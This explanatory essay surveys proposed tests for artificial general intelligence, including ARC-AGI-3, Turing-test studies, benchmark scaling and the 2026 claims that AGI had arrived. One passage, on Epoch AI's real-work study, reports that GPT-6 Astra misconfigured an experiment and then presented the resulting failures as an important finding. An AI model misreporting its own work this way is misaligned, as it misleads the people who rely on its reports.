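*Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?* (Mueller, 2008) describes an early plan for a broad test of this kind, which came from a programme on brain-inspired AI run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Mueller's "cognitive decathlon" had about 20 tasks in six groups: vision, search, manual control, memory, language and simple movements such as following an object with the eyes. He chose a two-year-old child as the standard because he wanted a test that a machine might pass within five years.

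In one task, a machine has to visit several lights in a room by a short route. People's routes are typically only about 5 per cent longer than the shortest one, and the time they need grows in proportion to the number of stops. Mueller distinguished several degrees of success. A machine shows competence if it does at least as well as a typical person, and resemblance if it also makes typical human errors. It shows verisimilitude if nobody could pick out its results from a set of human ones, so a machine that always found the shortest route might fail at this level. He planned to require only competence at first and resemblance later.

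DARPA did not fund the later phases, so the decathlon never tested the machines it was meant for. Mueller (2010) later made many of the tasks available in software for psychology experiments. In *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon*, Simpson and Twardy compared the tasks with the CHC model of human abilities and suggested more tests to fill the gaps.

Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, tried to get a research community to work on shared tasks. Drawing on a 2009 workshop in Tennessee, the 12 authors reported no consensus on the definition of general intelligence but thought researchers could agree on a practical goal. They adopted the goal of the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who wanted general-purpose systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do.

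They listed 14 areas of competence, including planning, emotion and social interaction, and seven scenarios in which to test them. In one, a robot makes coffee in a stranger's house, and in another, a system learns video games that its developers have never seen, by trying the controls and watching what happens. As a rough yardstick, they suggested that good results on tasks covering half the areas, in several scenarios, would be very substantial progress, and that covering 90 per cent of the areas would be almost AGI. They did not derive these figures from anything, and they admitted that their list was probably neither necessary nor sufficient for general intelligence.

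They also identified a way to cheat, which they called the "big switch statement". A developer could write a separate narrow program for every task and add a switch that picks the right one. To counter this, they proposed testing broad families of tasks, many of which require learning. They preferred a shared map to a contest because its organisers would have to prioritise some tasks, which would favour some approaches to AI over others.

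Four years later, Sam Adams, the lead author, and two colleagues at IBM proposed a contest anyway, called the I-athlon. It has about 20 candidate events, such as translation, planning and common-sense physics. In one, a contestant puts the shuffled frames of a video back in order. Software generates fresh questions so that contestants can't memorise the answers. Anyone can check a result by entering the same starting number to regenerate the test.

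Every event has the same five levels. The first four match levels of human skill, which organisers would establish by having large numbers of people take the tests online. The fifth is for performance some multiple better than the top human level. These levels would prevent a victory like the motorcycle's in the decathlon, because nobody could earn an enormous score in a single event. The organisers would still have to weight the events, and Adams and his colleagues expected agreement on the weights to be difficult.

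Their model for revising the tests was the CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites use to keep out automated programs. Whenever programs learned to read one kind, designers made a harder one, and each success by the programs marked an advance in AI.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, see the same history as a warning. They say a test fitted to current technology will need constant updating, and they complain that designers of such tests have no formal definition of the ability they want to measure. They favour deriving a test from a mathematical definition and adjusting its difficulty to each subject. People, animals and machines could then do the same tasks through different interfaces.

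When researchers tried a prototype test, people did not clearly beat simple learning programs. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly. Their conclusion is sensible, but it relies on a prior belief that people are more intelligent than those programs. A test derived from a definition may therefore also need revision when its results look wrong.

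### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, proposed a scale on which systems could be placed as they improve. The authors, all at Google DeepMind, rate performance and generality separately, and measure generality by the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance. Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists the six levels of performance:

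| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

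"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question. If a model drafts contracts better than 60 per cent of lawyers, it is Competent at drafting contracts. To be a Competent AGI, a system must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023, Morris and her colleagues rated ChatGPT and similar systems as Emerging AGI, although these systems were already Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays.

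Whether a system is Competent at "most" tasks depends on how testers divide the tasks. Suppose a list has ten tasks and a system is Competent at six of them. If testers split one of the other four into three separate tasks and the system fails all three, it is Competent at six of twelve, which is not most.

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that unambiguous ratings need a standard benchmark. They call for a "living benchmark", with a way for people to generate and agree on new tasks, but leave this work to others. *Researchers propose a taxonomy for artificial general intelligence* points out that the framework doesn't list the tasks that make a system general or give a method for selecting them.

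In Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues did part of this work, but they replaced the single level with a profile and compared machines with adults in general rather than skilled adults. A system could therefore be above the median under the 2026 framework without reaching the Competent level defined in 2023.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) also defines levels, but with numerical conditions. To reach the second level, for example, a system must keep improving itself for at least seven consecutive days in at least one field. People in different fields may tighten the thresholds over time. Testers would then need to state which year's thresholds they used, because the meaning of a rating would depend on them, just as the meaning of an IQ score depends on the year of its norms.

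### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI series has been through two such revisions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes all versions of the test as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet founded with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, now runs the series.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
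| Format | Grid puzzles with a few worked examples | Harder puzzles in the same format | Small games without instructions |
| Main challenge | Finding a new rule | Combining rules or applying several in sequence | Exploring, finding the goal and planning |
| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds per puzzle | 5 minutes per puzzle | 7 to 8 minutes per game |

Every puzzle in the first version has its own rule, so memorised solutions are no help. But *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the latest version, reports that the winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by brute force. It searched through combinations of simple operations that its designers had written by hand, so its score was little evidence of an ability to learn. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), work on a replacement began in late 2021, partly to make this kind of search less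 effective.

The first version remained in use in the meantime. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that the best score on the test's private puzzles rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent that year, still short of the 85 per cent needed for the grand prize. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, then made a breakthrough on the test. ARC Prize (2025) says the first version identified when AI moved "beyond pure memorization".

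For the second version, the foundation tested more than 400 people in person to make sure the puzzles were solvable. AI Engineer explains that each puzzle was solvable by some people, but not necessarily by everyone. ARC Prize reports that the best entry in its 2025 competition scored 24 per cent.

The third version replaces puzzles with games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so that players need only basic ideas such as objects, gravity, and the difference between inside and outside. These games resemble the video-game scenario that Adams and 11 co-authors suggested in 2012.

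To keep the games different from one another, the designers consider whether one program could solve two of them and be less than half as long as two separate solutions. If so, the games are probably too similar. The designers also check that random play does not win any level after the first.

The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. It paid participants $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered it for inclusion only if at least two of the ten completed every level at the first attempt.

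A system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. For each level, the human baseline is the middle performer among those who completed it, or the slower of the middle two. The score for a level is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

with a small bonus for beating the baseline. If the human baseline is 10 actions and an AI takes 20, it scores 25 per cent. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose an AI matches the baseline on the first three, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) ÷ 15, or 47 per cent.

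When the third version came out, six months before GPT-6 Astra, four leading models scored between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent. They must have failed most of the levels, because squaring alone would not lower scores this far. Testers stop a system after about five times as many actions as a human takes, so a system that completed every level just within the limit would still score about 4 per cent.

The foundation contrasts these scores with people's ability to solve 100 per cent of the games, but the two figures measure different things. A game counts as solvable even if eight of the ten people failed it. The human baseline also leaves out anyone who did not complete the level. A typical person scored by the same rules as the machines would almost certainly get less than 100 per cent.

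### Training to the test

The foundation has published 25 games and keeps 110 secret, half for testing companies' models and half for its competition. To test a company's model, the foundation has to send the games to the company's servers, which creates a small risk of a leak. Only a few partners have access to the competition set.

Keeping the puzzles secret was not enough to protect the earlier versions of the test. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The model may then have practised something very close to a secret puzzle, even though nobody leaked it. The foundation believes this happened with both earlier versions, whether or not developers intended it.

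As evidence, the foundation cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles represent colours as numbers, and the model's reasoning matched each number to the correct colour, although the prompt did not mention ARC or say which colour each number stood for. This strongly suggests that the model had trained on ARC material, but much of that material is public, and the example does not show how much this training raised the model's score.

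The designers of the third version therefore made the secret games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different rules. They do not report official scores on the public games, because a program can get 100 per cent on them by replaying a person's moves. But a developer could still train a model on many home-made games of the same general kind, and outsiders would have trouble detecting this.

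A harness can also be designed for a particular test. Researchers at Duke University built one that raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but the model scored 0 on another game with or without it. The foundation concluded that such a harness mostly reflects the intelligence of its designers, so it tests models with only a short, general prompt and lists results from custom harnesses separately.

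This rule is hard to apply consistently. The foundation expects companies to build the best ideas from harnesses into their own products, where testers can't see them. The same technique would then count in a company's official score but not in an independent researcher's.

A program can also score well by the wrong method without any training. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, wrote a program for a preview of ARC-AGI-3 that learned nothing in advance. It mapped the screens it had reached and systematically tried new actions. It solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels, far better than agents based on leading language models. The final scoring gives this approach less credit because it counts every exploratory move as an action.

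### Choosing tasks that machines fail

Even if nobody trains for the test, a designer who looks for tasks that machines do badly gets an unrepresentative sample. Suppose an AI can do 950 out of 1,000 tasks that people find easy. A designer builds a test from the other 50, and the AI scores zero. A year later, its successor can do the original 950 and 40 of the tasks on the test, so it scores 80 per cent. This looks like a huge advance, but the share of all 1,000 tasks that AI can do has risen only from 95 to 99 per cent.

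Such a test is useful for finding out what AI still cannot do. The foundation likewise says the series aims to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI. But the test is a poor guide to how much AI can do overall, and a low score on a new version does not mean that AI has become less capable or that earlier progress was not real.

The ARC-AGI series is meant to continue until people can no longer come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Chollet would then consider AGI to have arrived. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), which summarises an interview with Knoop, reports plans for a new version every year up to the fifth.

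Chollet's rule is a fixed definition of AGI, although it refers to tests that nobody has written yet. The foundation's paper also defines AGI directly, as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The tests change because each covers only a small part of that ability. The ARC series is therefore a weaker example of measuring AGI without defining it than it might seem.

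Before people can apply the rule, they must decide what "easy" means, and two successes out of ten is a generous standard. They must also decide whether household tasks such as folding laundry count, because puzzles could stop being difficult for a system long before housework does.

Failing to find a task that the AI cannot do also does not prove that none exists. If testers drew 300 tasks at random from an agreed collection and the AI did them all, they could be 95 per cent confident that it would fail no more than about 1 per cent of that collection. But designers of ARC puzzles invent tasks instead of drawing them from a collection, so nobody can calculate how likely they are to have missed a task that the AI would fail. A search by many independent teams would be more convincing than one by a single foundation.

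The rule would also exclude an AI that could do every job but had an odd weakness, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle, as the image classifier does. Human weaknesses don't count in the same way, because the rule considers only tasks that people find easy.

### Putting successive tests on one scale

If scores fall when a new test replaces an old one, researchers need to separate the difficulty of the test from the ability of the system. Psychologists have methods for this known as item response theory. One of the simplest is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. *Messier* (2026), which applies it to AI agents, gives the probability that a system succeeds at a task as

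P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

where e is about 2.718. A system whose ability equals the difficulty of the task has a 50 per cent chance of success. The table shows the expected scores of three systems on an old test, all of whose questions have difficulty 0, and a new one, all of whose questions have difficulty 4.

| System | Ability | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 88% | 12% |
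| B | 4 | 98% | 50% |
| C | 5 | 99% | 73% |

System A scores 88 per cent on the old test and 12 per cent on the new one, although the system has not changed. In practice, researchers have to work backwards from the scores. The natural logarithm of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equals ability minus difficulty. For system A, this is about 2 on the old test and −2 on the new one, so the new test is 4 units harder. If system C takes only the new test and scores 73 per cent, its ability is 1 unit above that test's difficulty. A's ability is 2 units below it, so researchers can place C 3 units above A, although C never took the old test.

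This works only if some systems take both tests. Otherwise, a low score could result from either a hard test or a weak system. The formula also shows why saturated tests are uninformative. An increase from 98 to 99 per cent corresponds to 0.7 units of ability, compared with 0.04 for an increase from 50 to 51 per cent. One or two faulty questions can therefore greatly change the estimate near the top of the scale.

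The Epoch Capabilities Index, by the research group Epoch AI, is a current scale of this type. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain its method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty, because scores rise more gradually on a benchmark whose questions vary widely in difficulty. They estimated every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

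They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark, at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale, GPT-4 had an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65, so the formula predicts scores of about 83 and 93 per cent on WinoGrande. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The published index uses different units. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, GPT-5's higher number does not mean it is 15 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 30°C is not twice as hot as 15°C.

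The rankings seem fairly robust. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the index with a measure built from different benchmarks and finds a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. This is good evidence that the index does not depend on a few particular tests, although both measures could miss abilities that benchmarks seldom cover.

Ho and colleagues assume that a single number can represent a model's ability, which they say is "of course not the case". Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. If one system leads on the old test and another leads on the new one, both by more than chance can explain, the tests must measure at least partly different abilities, because a difference in difficulty can't explain both results.

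For this reason, the first and second versions of ARC-AGI are easier to link than the second and third. The second has harder puzzles in the same format, but the third requires exploration, and its score measures efficiency as well as success. It is also hard to tell how difficult a new test is when almost every system scores near zero on it, so Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

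A linked scale can show progress across many generations of tests, but it has no natural point at which AGI begins. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that the Epoch index can combine many benchmarks because its units have no meaning outside the index, but that this also makes the index harder to interpret. Anyone who wanted to set the threshold for AGI at 200 on the index would have to find out what systems with that score can do.

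### Who has to agree

In all these projects, a small group designs the test and others show their acceptance by using it. Twelve researchers wrote the 2012 roadmap. Eight people at one company wrote *Levels of AGI* and asked the wider research community to help with the benchmark. The ARC series has a broader following. Its 2025 competition attracted 1,455 teams, and OpenAI used the first version to demonstrate its models' progress. Such use is a kind of consensus, but a team may enter a competition for the prize money without believing that the test measures general intelligence.

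Many of the people involved also have a stake in the results. Google DeepMind develops AI models, wrote two of the frameworks and paid for the research by Ho and colleagues, two of whom worked there. ARC Prize has announced that five leading AI companies are sponsoring the third version of its test. A company benefits from tests on which its models do well, while an organisation that runs a benchmark benefits if machines have not yet mastered it, because it then attracts more attention and entrants. These interests are a reason for outside checks, but they are not evidence that anyone has distorted a result.

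ARC Prize certifies scores on its secret tasks and has appointed an independent academic panel to audit the process. Such audits can catch errors, leaks and favouritism in the scoring, but even an accurately and fairly scored test can leave out abilities that matter. Guarding against that would require people outside the companies and benchmark organisations to help choose what to test. The 486 San Franciscans who tried the ARC games helped decide which ones were easy enough for people, but the designers had already decided that the test would consist of games.

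## What happened when AI systems passed the tests?

AI systems have passed two of the tests described so far: a version of Turing's imitation game in 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. The first result attracted little attention. After the second result, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia both said that AGI was here, but the foundation that runs the test did not.

### GPT-4.5 and the Turing test

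In a simplified version of Turing's game, the interrogator talks to only one party, which may be a person or a machine. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) found that interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54 per cent of five-minute conversations, real people in 67 per cent, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 22 per cent.

The original game is harder for the machine, because the interrogator questions a person and a machine at the same time and can compare them. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this version with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The interrogator saw two chats side by side and had five minutes to decide which was with a person. The AI's messages arrived after a short delay that imitated the time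 a person takes to read and type. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

Some models received a short prompt with instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human and background such as recent news. A longer prompt added the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, never ends a sentence with a full stop and usually replies in fewer than five words. The table shows how often interrogators chose the AI as the human.

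| System | Persona | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators would choose the AI about half the time if they could not tell it from a person, but also if they were bored and guessing. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this. Interrogators picked the person over ELIZA in 77 per cent of games, so most were paying attention. They chose GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more than 50 per cent of the time in both groups, so they found it more convincing than the people it played against. Turing had forecast only that interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time. GPT-4.5 met that forecast even without the persona, when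 interrogators identified the person in 64 per cent of games.

Turing imagined an interrogator asking for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. In Jones and Bergen's study, interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were most accurate when they said something strange or tried to override the model's instructions. They also did well when they took a gap in someone's knowledge as a sign of humanity. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests how humanlike a machine seems and is not a direct test of intelligence.

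The effect of the persona supports this conclusion. The rate at which interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human doubled from 36 to 73 per cent when Jones and Bergen told it to adopt a persona, although the longer prompt can hardly have doubled its ability to reason. They reply that it doesn't matter whether the model or the prompt gets the credit, since a developer could train the model to behave that way all the time. They also argue that superficial tricks cannot fully explain the result, because the model has to seem more human than an actual person. But in a short chat with replies of fewer than five words, style may be most of the evidence an interrogator gets. Jones and Bergen suggest longer games, expert interrogators and rewards for correct answers, any of which might change the result.

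A pass still shows that a model can take a stranger's place in a short text conversation without the other person noticing. This is useful to know for anyone worried about fraud, whatever it implies about AGI.

### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

No leading model had scored above 0.5 per cent when ARC-AGI-3 came out. GPT-6 Astra's results appeared about six months later, on 3 September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for the model on the same secret games, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The harness accounts for most of the difference.

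A game can take hundreds of steps, so the harness has to call the model repeatedly. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal conditions, so that their results can be compared. The model can carry notes forward from one call to the next, but it loses any reasoning it did not write down.

The provider harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Its results show how well the model performs with the memory management its developer designed for it. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons before acting.

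| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

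The worst result with the provider harness was 34 percentage points higher than the best result with the standard harness. So more reasoning did not make up for losing track of earlier reasoning, at least at these settings.

ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. However, the people who set the human baseline could remember their reasoning between moves, so in this respect the provider harness is closer to the conditions they played under. It also seems less open to the usual objection that the designers of special harnesses have done some of the thinking. The Duke University harness described earlier helped with one game but not another, whereas OpenAI's worked on nearly all the secret games. A footnote in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the company changed two settings to match real-world use and did not specifically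 target the test.

The standard harness lets everyone see what the model carries forward and allows fair comparisons. OpenAI's announcement lists Astra's 99.9 per cent beside 30.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and leaves out Astra's 62.7 per cent. Anyone comparing the two models would need to know whether Opus 5 had equivalent help. ARC Prize has decided to publish both kinds of result from now on, with labels.

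Neither score shows whether Astra would remember a game the next day. Both harnesses help it keep track of what it is doing during a game, but Hendrycks and colleagues require lasting memory.

### Fewer actions than people

ARC Prize compared the number of actions Astra took with the human baseline for each level. In the maximum-effort run with the provider harness, Astra used fewer actions on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. The result is impressive because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level.

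It also surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. Leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person. Astra kept track of the games in its own compact notation. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", recorded a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms.

Astra cost more per game than human testers did. Its 99.9 per cent run cost about $340 a game, assuming it played each of the 55 secret games once, while ARC Prize's human testers cost roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. But the baseline measures experience of the game, and on that measure Astra did better than the typical person who succeeded.

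ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI. It had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is rarely true outside a game. The AI researcher Toby Walsh said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of AGI, and that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test.

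### The AGI claims of September 2026

Brockman announced on the day of the release that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated". He also suggested that people might look back on this period as the time when somebody created AGI, adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Huang's announcement followed three days later. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

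On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years, ranging from Turing's game and making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen to Atari games, driving and autonomous scientific discovery. It first noted that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. For Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot account for.

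The AGI Society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, a more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but its discovery does not count as Astra's achievement.

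Three AI researchers whom Musser interviewed that month gave different answers. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years earlier: "We got AGI when we started to have language." A model has to learn a lot about the world to predict the next word of any text, and people can then ask it to do an open-ended range of things. In humans, language is a separate faculty, and people who lose it through brain damage may still play chess or do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas argues that language models don't separate language from other abilities in this way.

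Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, disagrees because today's models learn from far too much text and use too much computing power. He says a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read much less, yet would learn and reason better. ARC-AGI-3 cannot answer this objection because it counts the actions a model takes during a game, but not the text it learned from beforehand.

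Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. His own projects are a limited sample, though. OpenAI released Astra along with a new result in number theory that the model had helped to prove. Mathematicians had already shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 240 apart, and the new proof reduced that figure to 186, which few people could have done however long they took.

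The three disagree about what general intelligence requires. Agüera y Arcas looks for breadth, Bach for efficient learning and Goertzel for originality, so they could all accept Astra's score without changing their verdicts.

### The argument from many tests

Early in 2026, months before Astra, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AGI already existed. They used a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Daily Nous quotes their reasoning that nobody looks inside other people's heads to check that they understand. People infer intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, and the four argued that they should judge machines the same way. In their view, no single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates through increasingly hard tests, from conversation at the level of the Turing test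 to work comparable to that of human experts.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, a paper they later revised to address the commentary, object that the stages of the cascade do not all measure the same property. If each stage measures something different, passing more stages does not show that a machine has more of a single property called general intelligence. They note that systems that had mastered ARC-AGI-1 scored in the low single digits on ARC-AGI-2. That example is out of date, since OpenAI reports 95 per cent for Astra on ARC-AGI-2, but their argument does not depend on it.

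A fever, a shadow on an X-ray and a blood result measure different things, but together they can be good evidence of pneumonia because doctors understand how one illness causes all three. Nobody has a comparable explanation of how general intelligence causes a model's scores. Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues could answer that they don't need a common cause, because "general" means broad and a variety of tests is the right way to measure breadth. The strength of their evidence would then depend on the range of tests, and a set of mainly written tasks leaves out much of what people can do.

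Subasioglu and Subasioglu's second objection is that a test score reflects both what a system is capable of and what it has already encountered. A success or failure may therefore show only whether the relevant material was in the system's training. The secret games of ARC-AGI-3 reduce this problem but do not remove it.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, argues that people and machines should not face the same standard of evidence. A shopper can tell at a glance that fruit in a grocery store is real, but a glance would not be enough if the shopper knew that many people had been working hard to make imitation fruit. Engineers have built language models to produce humanlike answers, so Maudlin thinks it reasonable to ask how a model produces them. This is a good reason for caution about conversation, but it applies less to the ARC games, because imitating what people typically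 write would not reveal the rules of an unfamiliar game.

Another commenter, Daniel Story, finds the commentary inconsistent because it defines AGI by what humans can do, yet treats the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. Against this demand, the commentary cites the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose intelligence did not depend on his movements, and an imaginary alien that communicates only by radio. Story replies that the alien might be intelligent without having AGI as the commentary defines it, because some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body.

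The commentary also rejects the complaint that models need much more data than children do. It gives the example of a chess master who took ten years to learn the game but plays as well as one who reached the same level in a year. Legg and Hutter would agree that a system's intelligence depends on its results. Chollet and Bach would say that the example confuses skill with intelligence. Ignoring learning speed is reasonable when choosing a player for a tournament, but a slow learner is a worse choice for work that keeps changing.

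### Test scores and real work

An October 2026 study by Epoch AI tested six models on realistic versions of its own employees' work, using 11 tasks such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each meeting an average of 65 per cent of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work.

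Hong and colleagues count 65 per cent as a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to write, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to follow, but it crammed so much into a chart that the chart was hard to read. The models generally did better at well-defined tasks, such as programming, than at tasks that required judgement.

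In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in November. Again, none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, a large gap that the Epoch Capabilities Index did not predict, since it rates the two roughly level. Two Claude models did meet the standard Epoch AI would expect of a contractor when analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

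These findings come from a few tasks at one employer, which also did the grading. But other tests of paid work point the same way:

- The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of projects on which AI did at least as well rose from 2.5 per cent at the benchmark's release to 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5.
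- GDPx covers fields such as chip design, law and finance. The best model scored 12 per cent when Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, introduced it on 2 November. In an update on 26 November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first but judged it bad at software engineering.
- In a trial of AI agents as independent researchers, each run lasted six days with a budget of $3,000. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that the agents wrote complete papers, but that these earned scores of "reject" or "strong reject".

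Low scores on such tests do not show that AI is below the level of an ordinary person. Different professionals can do the projects in the Remote Labor Index, but hardly anyone could do all the architecture, animation and data analysis. One person who attempted every project might score below 15.8 per cent. Most adults would also fail Epoch AI's tasks. The results are better evidence against the claim that AI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, because employers and clients can hire specialists.

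They are also consistent with Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3. A game has a goal and a definite end, whereas nobody can tell a researcher exactly when a chart is clear or which finding matters. ARC Prize had pointed out this limit of its games before Hong and colleagues published their results. So the same family of models can improve a famous result about prime numbers and misread its own failed experiment. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI".

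### Moving the goalposts

People who believe that AGI has arrived often accuse critics of moving the goalposts, an accusation with a long history. The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how chess lost its importance in discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. It also recounts cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's argument that people dismiss such abilities as merely mechanical so they can keep seeing humans as special. A friend of the article's author thinks most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman.

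But researchers also replace tests for good reasons, and a bad test may reveal its faults only when a machine passes it. Three questions can help to distinguish a correction from a refusal to accept the result:

1. Did anyone point out the test's limits before a machine passed it?
2. Does the new test measure something that people had already named as part of general intelligence?
3. Would ordinary people pass the new test?

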